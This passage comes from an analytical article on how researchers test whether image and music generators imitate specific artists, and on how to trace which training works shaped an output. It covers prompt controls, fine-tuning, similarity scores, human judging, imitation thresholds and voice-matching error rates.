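Frochte also tried CSLS, the correction for crowded regions, but it made little difference, even for Levitan and Doré, whose gaps became positive. With CSLS, the intended artist came first for 82 of 95 and 3 of 92 pictures.

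### Leaving out the name

Even the perfect result for Goya was weak evidence of imitation. Frochte repeated the Goya prompts with three of the models but removed his name, leaving only the technique and the scene. Goya's pool still came first for all 18 pictures. The generated pictures were all etchings, like his works in the collection, and the score reflected that shared technique.

Frans Hals worked in oils, like most painters in the collection, so technique alone could not single him out. His pool came first for 16 of 18 pictures when the prompt named him and for 10 of 18 when it did not. Naming him made a difference, but more than half of the pictures made without his name would still have counted as imitations of him. The prompts described his own paintings, which probably raised that figure. Measuring how often ordinary portraits pass as his would also require prompts that do not describe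 any of his works.

This control can reveal more for the effort than any other step in the procedure. It needs no new reference works and only doubles the number of pictures. Without it, Goya would look like the clearest case of imitation in the test.

### After fine-tuning

A model may also fail to imitate an artist because it has learned little about the name. Frochte therefore fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an older model, on individual artists with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. He used between 52 and 120 works per artist and held out other works for scoring. The artists included three pairs in which the score had confused one artist with the other. For each picture, he checked whether it was closer to the works of its own artist or those of the other artist in the pair.

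Every picture made to imitate Sharaku, Shishkin or John William Godward was closer to that artist's works than to those of the artist he was paired with. Pictures made to imitate the other artist in each pair were rarely closer to the intended artist's works: only 2 of 60 for Kyōsai (paired with Sharaku), 9 of 60 for Levitan (with Shishkin) and none of 57 for Frederic Leighton (with Godward). With CSLS, the figures rose to 44 for Kyōsai and 18 for Levitan, but only 2 for Leighton.

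Frochte thought the pictures from the fine-tuned models showed the artists' palette, composition and brushwork, though he did not test this with other viewers. If he is right, the models had learned the styles but the score could not detect them. Three pairs and one generator are too few to establish a general rule, but if an artist has a negative gap, a low score is poor evidence that the fine-tuning failed.

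Fine-tuning also had less effect than one might expect for Monet and Hokusai, who had no such close partner in the test. Before fine-tuning, neither artist's pool ranked first for any of 66 pictures. Afterwards, Monet's ranked first for 13 of 48 and Hokusai's for 3 of 39.

### Pastiches of twelve contemporary artists

Dinu and colleagues asked whether newer models imitate better. They prompted the model for a work "in the spirit, technique and style of the artist" but with a different composition and concept, and told it not to copy. The table shows the average cosine distance from the originals, on all five networks, for Gemini's pastiches and ChatGPT's earlier ones.

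| Network | What the researchers used it for | ChatGPT | Gemini | Closer to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-Style | Texture and colour | 0.063 | 0.064 | ChatGPT |
| CLIP | Meaning and subject | 0.197 | 0.167 | Gemini |
| ResNet50-Style | Artistic style | 0.454 | 0.441 | Gemini |
| DINOv2 | Fine visual detail | 0.463 | 0.461 | Gemini |
| VGG19 | Perceptual features | 0.674 | 0.699 | ChatGPT |

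Gemini does better on three networks and ChatGPT on two, but most of the differences are tiny. On DINOv2, the models differ by 0.002, while the distances for Gemini's pastiches have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Only CLIP shows a sizeable change, and it responds mainly to a picture's subject matter, which the prompt had asked the models to change.

The networks also score individual pictures differently. In the ChatGPT experiment, correlations between pairs of networks ranged from 0.54 to 0.60. Among Gemini's pastiches, the correlation between AdaIN-Style and DINOv2 was only 0.29, so a picture that matched the original's texture often differed from it in composition. Dinu and colleagues recommend reporting several measures side by side. This is better than hiding the differences behind one number, but it lets each party in a dispute quote the measure it prefers, so the researcher has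 to decide beforehand which measure answers the question.

The study had no decoys. Each artist supplied three works, preferably in different styles or techniques, and the researchers compared each pastiche only with the work they had uploaded. The distances therefore show how close a pastiche is to one work, but not whether it is closer to that artist's work than to anyone else's. One could test this with the same data by measuring how far each pastiche is from the other eleven artists' originals.

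### When people judge the pictures

The artists' grades were clearer than the networks' results. The artists recognised more of their own style in Gemini's pastiches than in ChatGPT's, but gave Gemini's a lower average grade for artistic value, 4.26 out of 10 compared with 4.83. Their comments were more informative than the grades. Grigorescu thought one of Gemini's pictures had followed his concept and composition but missed his technique and style. He called it "closer to forgery than to pastiche" and thought it forged Egon Schiele.

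Others can also check some of an artist's comments. Oana Năstăsache objected to a combination of ochre and green that she said she would never use. Artists know their own choices better than anyone, but they have an interest in the outcome, so looking for that combination in her paintings would give stronger evidence than her grade.

Studies with lay viewers have asked several different questions:

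- In *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), 30 people assigned generated pictures to Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol or Caravaggio. They could consult reference works throughout and did not know which method had produced each picture. On average, two participants gave the same answer 68.2% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.592. The study tested ways of removing an artist's style from a model, so some of the pictures probably had little style left to recognise. On the other hand, the five painters are very unlike one another, and people would probably agree less about Levitan and Shishkin.
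- *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) includes a survey on models fine-tuned on individual artists. Online workers saw samples of an artist's work and rated how successfully a generated picture mimicked their style, ignoring the content. They considered the imitation successful in over 70% of comparisons. The question concerned only the target artist, so a picture in the general manner of the genre could also have received a good rating.
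- *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) asked members of the public to tell human-made pictures from generated ones. They took the generated pictures for human work in less than 30% of cases. This doesn't measure style imitation, since a viewer can see that a machine made a picture and still recognise Van Gogh's style in it.

Automatic graders are a poor substitute for human ratings. *StyleJudge* compared several graders with 878 human ratings of pictures repainted in various styles. The best grader's scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.291 for styles in its training data and 0.381 for new ones. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in people's ratings.

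Human judgement should outrank a score when the score cannot be used to identify the artist's real work. For artists with a negative gap, Frochte would first try having people compare the pictures with reference works. Human judgement should also come first when the legal question is what people recognise, as in a trade dress claim. A CSD score does not show whether buyers would notice the likeness, so a low score does not outweigh evidence that most buyers name the artist when they see a picture.

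*Beyond Starry Night* (2026) tests imitations of Van Gogh and of Qi Baishi, a Chinese painter who used sparse ink and colour. It combines automatic scores with rankings by experts and by people with art training, who did not know how each picture had been made. It uses human judges because software struggles to tell whether a picture fits a particular period of the artist's career, or whether its motifs and handling of paint are right for that period. On these points, a specialist's reasons deserve more weight than a similarity score.

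In a fair test of imitation, viewers don't know which artist the prompt named. The test mixes generated pictures with little-known authentic works by that artist and works by decoy artists, and lets viewers answer "none of these". The researcher then reports how often viewers named the artist for each kind of picture and how much the viewers agreed with one another.

### What a model can do and what users get

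Poor results with an artist's name do not show that a model cannot imitate the style. Frochte asked FLUX.1-dev for 66 pictures in the name of each of 15 artists, using 22 neutral subjects. La Tour's pool ranked first for 32 of the 66 pictures made in his name, but Van Gogh's ranked first for one of his and Monet's for none. Van Gogh and Monet were both among the artists that ArtSavant's classifier recognised most often in pictures from older models. The studies used different generators and scores, so the drop can't be attributed to FLUX alone. Frochte points out that a low figure may reflect how well the model learned the name, how it responds to the prompt, or the score itself.

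Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Adobe found that including an artist's name in the prompt often had little or no effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, even when the prompt was simple. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, but that these models might still reproduce a style if the user describes it. A test of what a model can do therefore has to include prompts that describe the style without naming the artist, and uploaded works where the software accepts them. Fine-tuning needs a separate test because it supplies the artist's works to the model. If it succeeds, it shows what a determined user with those works can achieve, but not whether the company's model could already imitate the style.

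Measuring what users get in practice requires a sample of real prompts. Among 10,000 prompts by Midjourney users, 14.7% named one artist, 10.8% named several and 74.5% named none. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* also measures how much less effect an artist's name has in the long prompts that people often write. For SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the average CLIP similarity between pictures generated from the same prompt with and without the artist's name was 0.571 for short prompts and 0.738 for long ones. Pictures generated with the name were also less similar to the average of the artist's real works when the prompt was long (0.476) than when it was short (0.570).

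Somepalli and colleagues' search results do not support their conclusion that complex prompts lead to more style copying. CSD's nearest match had one of the requested styles for only 5.7% of pictures from users' prompts, less than a quarter of its success rate with simple prompts. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts asked for different styles. Somepalli and colleagues also tried pairs of artists' names on SDXL Turbo, and the artist whose style the model reproduced better when named alone usually dominated the picture. An artist whose name appears in many prompts may therefore have little influence on the results.

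Testing a name filter requires two sets of prompts, both run with the filter on. The first set consists of prompts that users actually write, and the researcher counts refusals as well as imitations. The second set asks for the same subjects but replaces the artist's name with a description, to test whether users can still get the style by rewording their requests. Both sets are needed because a filter that blocks every name may greatly reduce imitation in ordinary use while leaving the model just as capable of it.

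Some art-sharing sites prohibit pictures generated from prompts that name an artist, but they usually see only the picture, not the prompt. In the Carnegie Mellon and Adobe study, the best software could tell whether a short prompt had contained an artist's name 92.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For long prompts, the best result was 70.7%.

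## Testing whether the likeness comes from the artist's own works

Even if most pictures generated with Greg Rutkowski's name in the prompt match his works, the model may not have learned his style from those works. His paintings are the obvious source, but other sources could produce much the same pictures. The source matters for copyright, because an artist has to prove copying, and for any scheme that pays artists for the use of their works in training.

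### Rival explanations

The model may have learned the style from other people's works. Followers imitate a popular painter, and members of a school share subjects, colours and ways of handling paint. If followers post their imitations with the original artist's name in the caption, a model can learn to connect the name with the style without being trained on any of the artist's own works.

The likeness may also come from the prompt's other words, as with the etchings that were still closest to Goya's works after Frochte removed Goya's name from the prompt. A model trained on many etchings by other artists might produce such pictures equally well.

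These explanations make different predictions:

| Source of the likeness | Prompt without the artist's name | Model retrained without the artist's works | Model retrained without the followers' works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist's own works | The likeness usually weakens | It mostly disappears | It changes little |
| Works by followers or the same school | It weakens if their captions used the artist's name | It changes little | It mostly disappears |
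| A general description in the prompt | It stays as long as the description stays | It changes little | It changes little |

A picture's likeness to an artist's style can have more than one source. If a model was trained on works by both the artist and many followers, removing the artist's works from the training data may change little, because the model can still learn the style from the followers' pictures. A likeness that remains after the removal therefore doesn't rule out that the artist's works contributed to the original likeness.

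### Stable Diffusion with and without Rutkowski

The comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 looks like such a retraining experiment. Somepalli and colleagues measured Rutkowski's low score in version 2.1 before they learned of the report that his work was missing from its training data, so the report can't have influenced the measurement. They then suggested that Stability AI had also excluded Ruan Jia, Wadim Kashin, Anton Fadeev, Justin Gerard and Amano, or had removed their styles after training.

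The exclusion may not have happened, though. Somepalli and colleagues relied on an article by the news site Decrypt for this claim, but The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had denied removing artists' works. He said the results changed because the company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION's public data. He wrote that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. But Mostaque had a reason to be careful about what he said. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported that he was less keen to discuss whether the company had made the change to avoid legal action.

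Comparing the two versions therefore can't show whether missing paintings caused the drop in Rutkowski's score. If Mostaque was right, Rutkowski's pictures may have influenced the first version indirectly through CLIP, which OpenAI trained on undisclosed data. Searching only the image generator's training data would miss that influence.

A fair experiment would remove only the artist's works from the training data and keep the text encoder, settings and starting noise the same. It would also need a control model trained without an equal number of randomly chosen pictures, because any change to the data alters the output a little.

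### How many works imitation requires

If a model usually has to be trained on a certain number of an artist's works before it can imitate the artist's style, knowing that number would help to choose between the explanations. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) calls this number the imitation threshold.

The ideal way to find the threshold for one artist is to train a series of models on different numbers of the artist's works. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for an artist with 100,000 images, since training Stable Diffusion once cost about $600,000. They instead compared many artists within models that already existed:

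1. They chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists from WikiArt. Some had no images in the training data and others had more than 10,000.
2. They searched the training captions for each name. They then used CLIP to discard pictures that weren't art, and CSD to discard pictures too unlike the artist's works on WikiArt.
3. They generated 1,000 pictures per artist from five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the name.
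4. They scored each artist by the average CSD similarity between the generated pictures and the ten training images most like them.
5. They sorted the artists by number of training images and used a statistical method to find where the average score first jumped.

| Model | Threshold for classical artists | Threshold for modern artists |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 images | 198 images |
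| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 images | 241 images |

Verma and colleagues give their thresholds as 200 to 600 images, but that range also includes results from an experiment on the faces of celebrities and politicians. They conclude that models can't imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, but their own results for classical artists contradict this.

The method depends on three assumptions:

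- Artists with the same number of images are equally easy to learn.
- Nothing else affects both the number of images and the score.
- Every image contributes equally.

Verma and colleagues tested the assumption that artists are equally easy to imitate by comparing the scores of artists whose image counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference was close to zero, but positive and negative differences cancel out in such an average, so individual artists could still differ a lot.

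The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of the number of training images. The ten most similar of one artist's 10,000 images are likely to be closer to any given picture than the ten most similar of another artist's 50, even if the model learned nothing from those images. CSD itself was trained on captioned images from LAION, so it may more reliably recognise artists who are common there.

To check the scores against human judgement, Verma and colleagues asked one art expert to rate pictures in 20 styles, half of which scored below the threshold. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the scores and agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. This is encouraging, but one expert's ratings of 20 styles are limited evidence.

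Counting images by name can also give badly wrong totals. Stable Diffusion imitated Gustav Adolf Mossa well, although the researchers had found only 19 images under his full name. Searching for "Mossa" alone gave 15,850. An expert who counts an artist's images for a court should therefore also search for nicknames, online handles and misspellings.

The number of training images that show Rutkowski's work is uncertain. Waxy.org's *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* describes a search tool for about 0.5% of the images first used to train Stable Diffusion. Only 15 captions in that subset mention him. If the subset were typical, the full set would contain about 3,000 such captions, far above any of the thresholds. But the subset may not be typical. Verma and colleagues also found that, on average, only 60% of images whose captions mention a person or artist show that person or the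 artist's work.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than the earlier versions, and Verma and colleagues also suspect that the text encoder is the cause. Five models from the first series, which share an encoder, had nearly equal thresholds for politicians' faces, between 234 and 252 images. The threshold for version 2.1 was 369. This fits Mostaque's explanation, but version 2.1 was also trained on a larger collection of images, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the encoder.

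A threshold is most useful when the count is low. If a thorough search finds only 20 of an illustrator's pictures in the training data and the model still imitates her closely, her followers' work or a general prompt become more likely explanations. A count above the threshold means only that the model had enough of her work to learn from, not that the likeness came from it. The thresholds also don't apply to fine-tuning, for which 32 of Hollie Mengert's illustrations were enough.

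### Estimating the influence of each training work

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training work contributed to a particular output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) defines training images as influential if the model could not have produced the output had it been trained without them. Nobody can retrain a large model for every possible set of missing images, so researchers look for faster ways to estimate influence.

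One shortcut reverses the question. Researchers adjust the model until it becomes worse at reconstructing the generated picture, while trying to keep the rest of its knowledge. They then check which training images it has also become worse at reconstructing. The score for a training image z is

Influence(z) = error on z after forgetting − error on z before forgetting

Suppose the error on one training image rises from 0.100 to 0.130 and the error on another rises from 0.100 to 0.101. Their scores are 0.030 and 0.001, so the method ranks the first image as far more influential.

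The slow method took 2.28 hours to rank a collection of only 100,000 training images by their influence on one generated picture. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an embedding to predict its rankings, which reduced the time to about 19 milliseconds. To test each method on 110 generated pictures, they removed the 4,000 images it ranked highest for each picture, retrained the model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. A lower CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures meant that the method had identified the influential images better.

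| How the 4,000 images were chosen | Time per picture | Similarity of the new picture to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 0.785 |
| Closest by CLIP | 10 milliseconds | 0.679 |
| Closest by DINO | 12 milliseconds | 0.627 |
| Forgetting method | 2.28 hours | 0.580 |
| Embedding trained on the forgetting method | 19 milliseconds | 0.605 |

Choosing images by visual similarity alone worked better than choosing them at random, so likeness is some evidence of influence. Methods that take account of the model's behaviour worked better still. The experiment used MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, so it doesn't show how well any of these methods traces a painter's style.

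Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so Wang and colleagues could check only whether the fast method reproduced the slow method's rankings, not whether those rankings were right. The slow method's rankings also followed the captions more closely than the images. A follower's picture with Rutkowski's name in the caption might therefore rank above one of his own paintings whose caption doesn't name him.

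*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) estimates how leaving out a training image would change the way a diffusion model removes noise from versions of the generated picture. The researchers tested the estimates by retraining models on three collections, including the artworks in ArtBench-10. Their method matched or beat the best earlier ones. A faster version kept most of the accuracy and ran in milliseconds, which would make it practical to check every picture a service produces.

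In a dispute about style, these methods also need to show which training images influenced an output's style and which influenced its other features. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives the example of a watercolour of the Pokémon character Eevee in a bamboo forest. By weighting parts of the network differently, the researchers retrieved separate training images for the style, the subject and the background. They could check the result because they had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images whose roles they knew.

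A ranking of single works can still mislead an artist, because some training image always ranks first, even if it had almost no influence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fast method loses information about how strong or widely spread the influence is. Testing one work at a time can also miss real influence. Removing one of Monet's many water lily paintings from the training data might change almost nothing, because the others teach the model the same style, even if removing them all might change a great deal. A test of style should therefore remove the artist's works as a group and compare the effect with that of removing a similar artist's works.

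### Attribution in music

Testing attribution in music requires models whose sources are known. Yu and Liu (2026) made 648 such models for *TrueMuse* by fine-tuning three music generators on small sets of clips. Some sets contained three or six clips by one of 50 musicians, each clip from a different track. They then generated music from prompts such as "a rock song by" followed by a made-up word in place of the musician's name, and used four audio networks to search for the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones.

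With three clips per musician, an average of 30.5% of the source clips appeared among the ten closest matches. The figure was 46.5% for instruments and 10.1% for genres. Across all kinds of source, it was 48.7% for Stable Audio Open and 14.0% for AudioLDM2. Yu and Liu suspect that Stable Audio Open stays closer to its training clips, so the search may work best when the output comes closest to copying.

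They also report that attribution became harder with more source clips. After they trained an extra layer to improve the search, it found 35.2% of a musician's clips when there were three and 21.4% when there were six. But that is about 1.1 and 1.3 clips, so the search found slightly more clips when there were six. In a dispute, naming the right musician may matter more than finding every clip.

The benchmark tests only methods that search for similar recordings. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) notes that such searches are useful for finding reproduced works but can't by themselves establish how a training work influenced an output. It also describes systems that record which music went into each generation. Those records would show whether an uploaded song was used, but not whether songs in the training data influenced the output.

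*ARIA* (2026) offers checks on methods that estimate how much each training track influenced an output, and it separates the estimates by musical aspect. On a model that generates notes instead of sound, the checks ranked four methods in the same order as retraining did. On an audio model, they showed that some methods named nearly the same tracks for every output. A song's appearance on such a list is not evidence that it influenced the disputed output, and an opposing expert could reveal the problem by running the method on a few unrelated songs.

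### What an outsider can infer

Most of these tests need the training data, and the more accurate ones also need the model itself. Developers have both, but artists usually have only the output. If the data are public, artists can search them. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes a site that lets anyone search LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion images. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes comparing small patches of generated and training images, which requires the training images but not the model. The paper calls attribution without the model an open challenge.

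Finding an artist's works in the training data proves that the model had access to them but not that they influenced its output. Failing to find them is weaker evidence about access, because the works may appear under another name or may have reached the model through its text encoder or another generator's output.

If the training data are secret, an outsider can still find evidence against some explanations. A close copy of a particular work is strong evidence that the model trained on that work or a copy of it. Similarly, the pen name on ChatGPT's fake New Yorker cartoon suggests that Brendan Loper's cartoons were in the data, and a singer's recognisable voice in generated audio might suggest that the singer's recordings were. If the output merely resembles the artist's work, a researcher can check whether it is closer to that work than the followers' pictures are, and whether it shares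 minor habits of the artist that the followers lack.

Dates can also help, because if an artist changed style after the developer collected its data, a model trained on the artist's works should reproduce only the older style. This test can't rule out that the model learned from followers, who would have imitated the older style too.

The researcher can also give the same prompts to another model whose training data are public and don't include the artist's works. If that model produces an equally close likeness, a general description or other artists' works could explain it. If it doesn't, the artist's works become a more likely source, although the two models will differ in other ways, as the two versions of Stable Diffusion did. An outsider has no comparable way to confirm a company's statement that it trained only on licensed works.

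## Testing music generators

A song can closely match an artist's work in its tune, overall sound or voice while differing in the other two. The tune is the melody and harmony, which people would still recognise if someone played the song on a piano. The overall sound comes from the arrangement and production, which cover the choice of instruments, the effects and the mix. The voice includes the singer's timbre and delivery, meaning how the singer times and stresses the words. The tests used for images also apply to music, but the tune, sound and voice each need their own tool.

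### A tool for each layer

To compare melody and harmony, researchers use version matching, which finds different recordings of the same song. A network such as CLEWS learns to give a song and its covers similar embeddings even when the tempo, instruments and singer change. Version matching misses a new song that follows a songwriter's habits without repeating a tune, just as a copy detector misses a new picture of a dragon in Greg Rutkowski's style.

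Researchers use audio embeddings to compare arrangement and production. CLAP is a pair of networks for sound and text, built much like CLIP, and MuQ-MuLan is a similar system trained specifically on music. Both take in the whole recording at once, so a high similarity may come from the genre, the instruments or the singer, and the score doesn't show which.

Researchers compare voices using singer verification, in which a network learns to give recordings of the same singer similar embeddings. This method captures timbre much better than delivery. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) warns that automatic measures of cloned voices often miss rhythm, emotion and emphasis.

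*On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* compares music similarity tools with the judgments of 83 listeners, most of them experienced musicians. The listeners heard a reference clip and two others, then chose which of the two better matched the reference in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre, or answered "neither". An older version-matching method agreed best with them on melody and harmony, and CLAP agreed best on voice, but no tool agreed with them on all five attributes.

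Most of the 180 sets of clips behind these results came from plagiarism examples and cover versions, so they usually contained a strong match. In another 120 sets, the researchers had used the generator Stable Audio Open to imitate the reference clip, but the imitations were poor. Listeners mostly answered "neither", and when they did choose a clip, the tools' scores had almost no relation to their choice. The tools always score one clip higher than the other, even if nobody hears a likeness in either.

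Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025), in *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, tested singer verification at Universal Music Group. They trained a network on authentic recordings from a company collection of 2,000 singers and reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the system mistakes different singers for the same person as often as it fails to match recordings of the same singer. The rate was 4.3% on the company's own collection, 15.6% on another set of real recordings, and 19.2% and 30.3% on two sets that included cloned voices.

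Even 4.3% is high for a search, because comparing one recording with all 2,000 singers at that cut-off would produce about 86 false matches. The higher rates are harder to interpret because many of the clones the network failed to match did not sound much like the singer. When Salvi and colleagues first filtered out poor clones, the two rates fell to 15.6% and 16.8%.

### Naming the artist from lyrics alone

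In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a music generator links lyrics to the artist who sang them. They chose 100 popular artists, 20 each from pop, rock, hip-hop, R&B and country, and collected 20 popular songs by each artist, none released after 2024. They gave the lyrics of these 2,000 songs to ACE-Step 1.5, an open-weights song generator. They supplied no artist's name, description of the music or reference recording, and disguised the names of artists who mention themselves in their lyrics.

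While ACE-Step generated each song, the researchers recorded the activity of its lyric encoder, the part of the network that processes the words, and averaged it into one list of numbers per song. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the artist from these numbers and tested it on songs it had not seen. The classifier was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

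Lyrics alone can hint at the artist, so the researchers ran the same test on weighted word counts, which gave 8.5%. The language-model embeddings that the lyric encoder starts from gave 15.3%. The rest of the gain came from the encoder's own layers, so the encoder must have learned something during ACE-Step's training that helps tell artists' lyrics apart. It may have learned this from these artists' songs, or learned to detect songwriting habits in general. A test on artists absent from the training data could separate these explanations, but the researchers couldn't be sure which artists were absent, because nobody outside the company knows which 1.8 million songs its developers used.

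Genre alone could not explain the 34.4% accuracy in identifying artists, although a similar classifier identified a song's genre 76.4% of the time. Someone who knew only the genre would still have to guess among 20 artists and would be right 5% of the time. The researchers also trained a separate classifier within each genre, again with a 5% chance of guessing correctly. Accuracy ranged from 33.8% for country to 58.5% for hip-hop.

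This check rules out the five broad genres as the explanation, but not narrower ones such as a regional scene with its own slang. In hip-hop, word counts alone reached 40.3%, so much of the result there probably comes from vocabulary.

Vohra and colleagues then tested the finished audio. They computed a MuQ-MuLan embedding for each generated song and trained the same kind of classifier on these embeddings. The classifier identified the artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% in the same test on the original recordings. With CLAP embeddings, the figures were 4.3% and 22.4%.

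| Artists compared | Chance | Original recordings (MuQ-MuLan) | Generated songs (MuQ-MuLan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1% | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| 20 in rock | 5% | 65.9% | 20.8% |
| 20 in hip-hop | 5% | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| 20 in R&B | 5% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| 20 in country | 5% | 55.8% | 14.5% |
| 20 in pop | 5% | 41.3% | 12.8% |

The 10.9% measures imitation only indirectly. The classifier learned from generated songs and then named the artist behind other generated songs, so the result shows that songs made from one artist's lyrics sound somewhat alike, which they could do without sounding like the artist. The researchers argue that the information must be in the sound because the audio networks never receive the lyrics. But the words are part of the sound, and a verse with many words produces a different rhythm from one with few, whoever sings it.

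Only version matching compared the generated songs with the original recordings. CLEWS placed the original among the ten closest of the 2,000 recordings for 2.2% of the generated songs, compared with 0.5% by chance. ACE-Step has an optional component that writes a description of the music from the lyrics and chooses a tempo and key. With it switched on, the figure rose to 5.5%, while the accuracy of naming the artist from the audio fell from 10.9% to 10.1%. In informal listening, these songs were closer to the originals in tune and structure but often had the wrong kind of voice or instruments, a difference that a single score for likeness to the artist would have hidden.

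### Comparing generated music with real performances

*Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning* makes the comparison missing from the lyrics experiment. The researchers used 779 solo performances by 12 jazz pianists, transcribed into notes by software. They trained a piano generator to follow a setting for each pianist, then used each setting to continue short passages from that pianist's real performances. A new classifier trained only on these continuations named the right pianist for 95.0% of 80 real performances that neither it nor the generator had seen, compared with 98.8% for a classifier trained on real performances.

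With the pianist setting on, an existing classifier attributed 70% of the generated stretches to the right pianist, compared with about 8% for guessing. The generated music must therefore contain features that distinguish the real pianists from one another. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 5% of the six-note sequences in the generated music also occurred in the training performances. However, some of the likeness may have come from the real passages that the generator continued, because the classifier still attributed 37% of the stretches to the right pianist when the researchers removed the setting.

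The success rate also varied by pianist, from 96% for Hank Jones and Dick Hyman to 29% for Cedar Walton. Andy LaVerne was easy to identify from his real performances, but the generator's imitations of him succeeded only 35% of the time. When the classifier failed to recognise Art Tatum, it chose Hyman in 82% of cases. Hyman had the most recordings in the collection, which may have biased the classifier, but he also wrote a book of studies in the styles of other jazz pianists.

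All of these figures come from an easy comparison, because the researchers chose the 12 pianists out of 30 whose playing was easiest to tell apart. They did not ask listeners to judge the music. The test also covers only notes, so it can't show whether a generator reproduces an artist's voice or production.

Nagarajan and Dong (2025), in *The Name-Free Gap*, tested full audio but with only two artists, the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. They made 70 clips per artist with a small version of Meta's MusicGen. Ten came from a plain description of the music, ten from the same description with the artist's name, and 50 from more detailed descriptions without the name. They used the same random starting points for each kind of prompt, so that only the wording changed. They then compared the clips with 15 short excerpts of the artist's real music, using CLAP and another audio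 network, VGGish.

Prompts with the artist's name generally produced the clips closest to the real music, and the detailed descriptions achieved much of the same effect. By one measure, however, clips made with Eilish's name were slightly further from the closest excerpt of her music than clips made from the plain description.

The researchers also scored the clips made from one artist's descriptions against the other's music, and the likeness generally improved less or got worse. This is a sensible control, but almost any measure would separate a breathy pop singer from a solo pianist. A harder test would have compared Einaudi with other composers of quiet, repetitive piano music.

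The choice of network matters as much for music as for pictures. Yu and Liu searched for the source clips of generated music and found 39.7% of them with the best of four networks and 12.9% with the worst. Two networks with the same design differed by four percentage points only because their developers had trained them on different music.

### From a familiar voice to the training data

Listeners who recognise a singer in generated music often conclude that the company trained on that singer's recordings. Coelho (2025) makes this argument in *The Artist is Present* about the song generator Udio, whose training data are secret. In May 2024 he prompted Udio with Philip Glass's name and the title of his opera *Einstein on the Beach*, and the result had the opera's repeating broken chords and gradual rhythmic changes. Because the prompt named one composition, the likeness could come from that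 opera rather than from features common to Glass's music.

Coelho's strongest example is Bon Iver, the project of the singer Justin Vernon. When prompts described the music without naming Vernon, most outputs lacked his vocal traits, but several had a falsetto that Coelho found unmistakably similar. He considers this the most direct evidence that Vernon's recordings were in the training data.

The experimenter usually generated 5 to 10 outputs per prompt, and sometimes 10 to 15. He judged the likeness himself, knowing which artist he was listening for, and did not compare the voices with those of similar singers. The experiment shows that Udio could sometimes produce a voice that reminded an attentive listener of Vernon, but it does not establish how often it did so or whether other listeners would agree.

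A generated voice can resemble a real person's by accident. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) collected recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, had a speech generator invent 60 voices from written descriptions with no reference recording, and compared these with about 1,100 of the actors. With a network trained on Japanese voice actors, 11.7% of the invented voices passed the cut-off for matching a real actor, compared with 16.7% for a general network trained on English speech.

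The generator's training data are also secret, so some of these matches could reflect real copying. Kato considers this unlikely to be the main cause, because the two networks never flagged the same voice. He also found false matches in recordings of 65 freelance actors who were not among the 1,100. The first network matched 17.5% of the recordings to somebody else, and the second matched 48.9%.

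These rates apply when someone hears a voice and then searches for a person it resembles. A chance match with one singer chosen in advance, as Vernon was, would be much rarer, so Coelho's inference is stronger than the rates alone suggest. However, picking the best of many attempts weakens it, as does the possibility that Udio learned the sound from other singers who use falsetto and vocal processing in a similar way. The outputs are moderate evidence that Udio's training data included recordings by Vernon or close imitators.

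A low similarity score doesn't rule out imitation. When Kato used one system to clone the voices of 120 actors in his database, one network missed 18% of the clones and another missed 32%. He found that generated speech differs systematically from real speech, so a cut-off set on real recordings rejects some faithful clones.

Listeners are not a reliable check on the software. Kato cites a preliminary experiment in which 798 regular viewers of an online performer compared acted voices. When one voice was the performer's and the other was someone else's, 56% thought both belonged to the same person.

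Details that have no musical reason to be in a song are better evidence about training data. Coelho mentions that the Recording Industry Association of America, the trade body for US record companies, found producers' spoken tags such as "CashMoneyAP" in songs made by Suno, another generator. A generator is very unlikely to invent such a tag, much as ChatGPT was unlikely to invent Brendan Loper's pen name. Recordings containing the tag were therefore probably in the training data, but this doesn't show that a song's style came from them.

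### When the service changes the prompt

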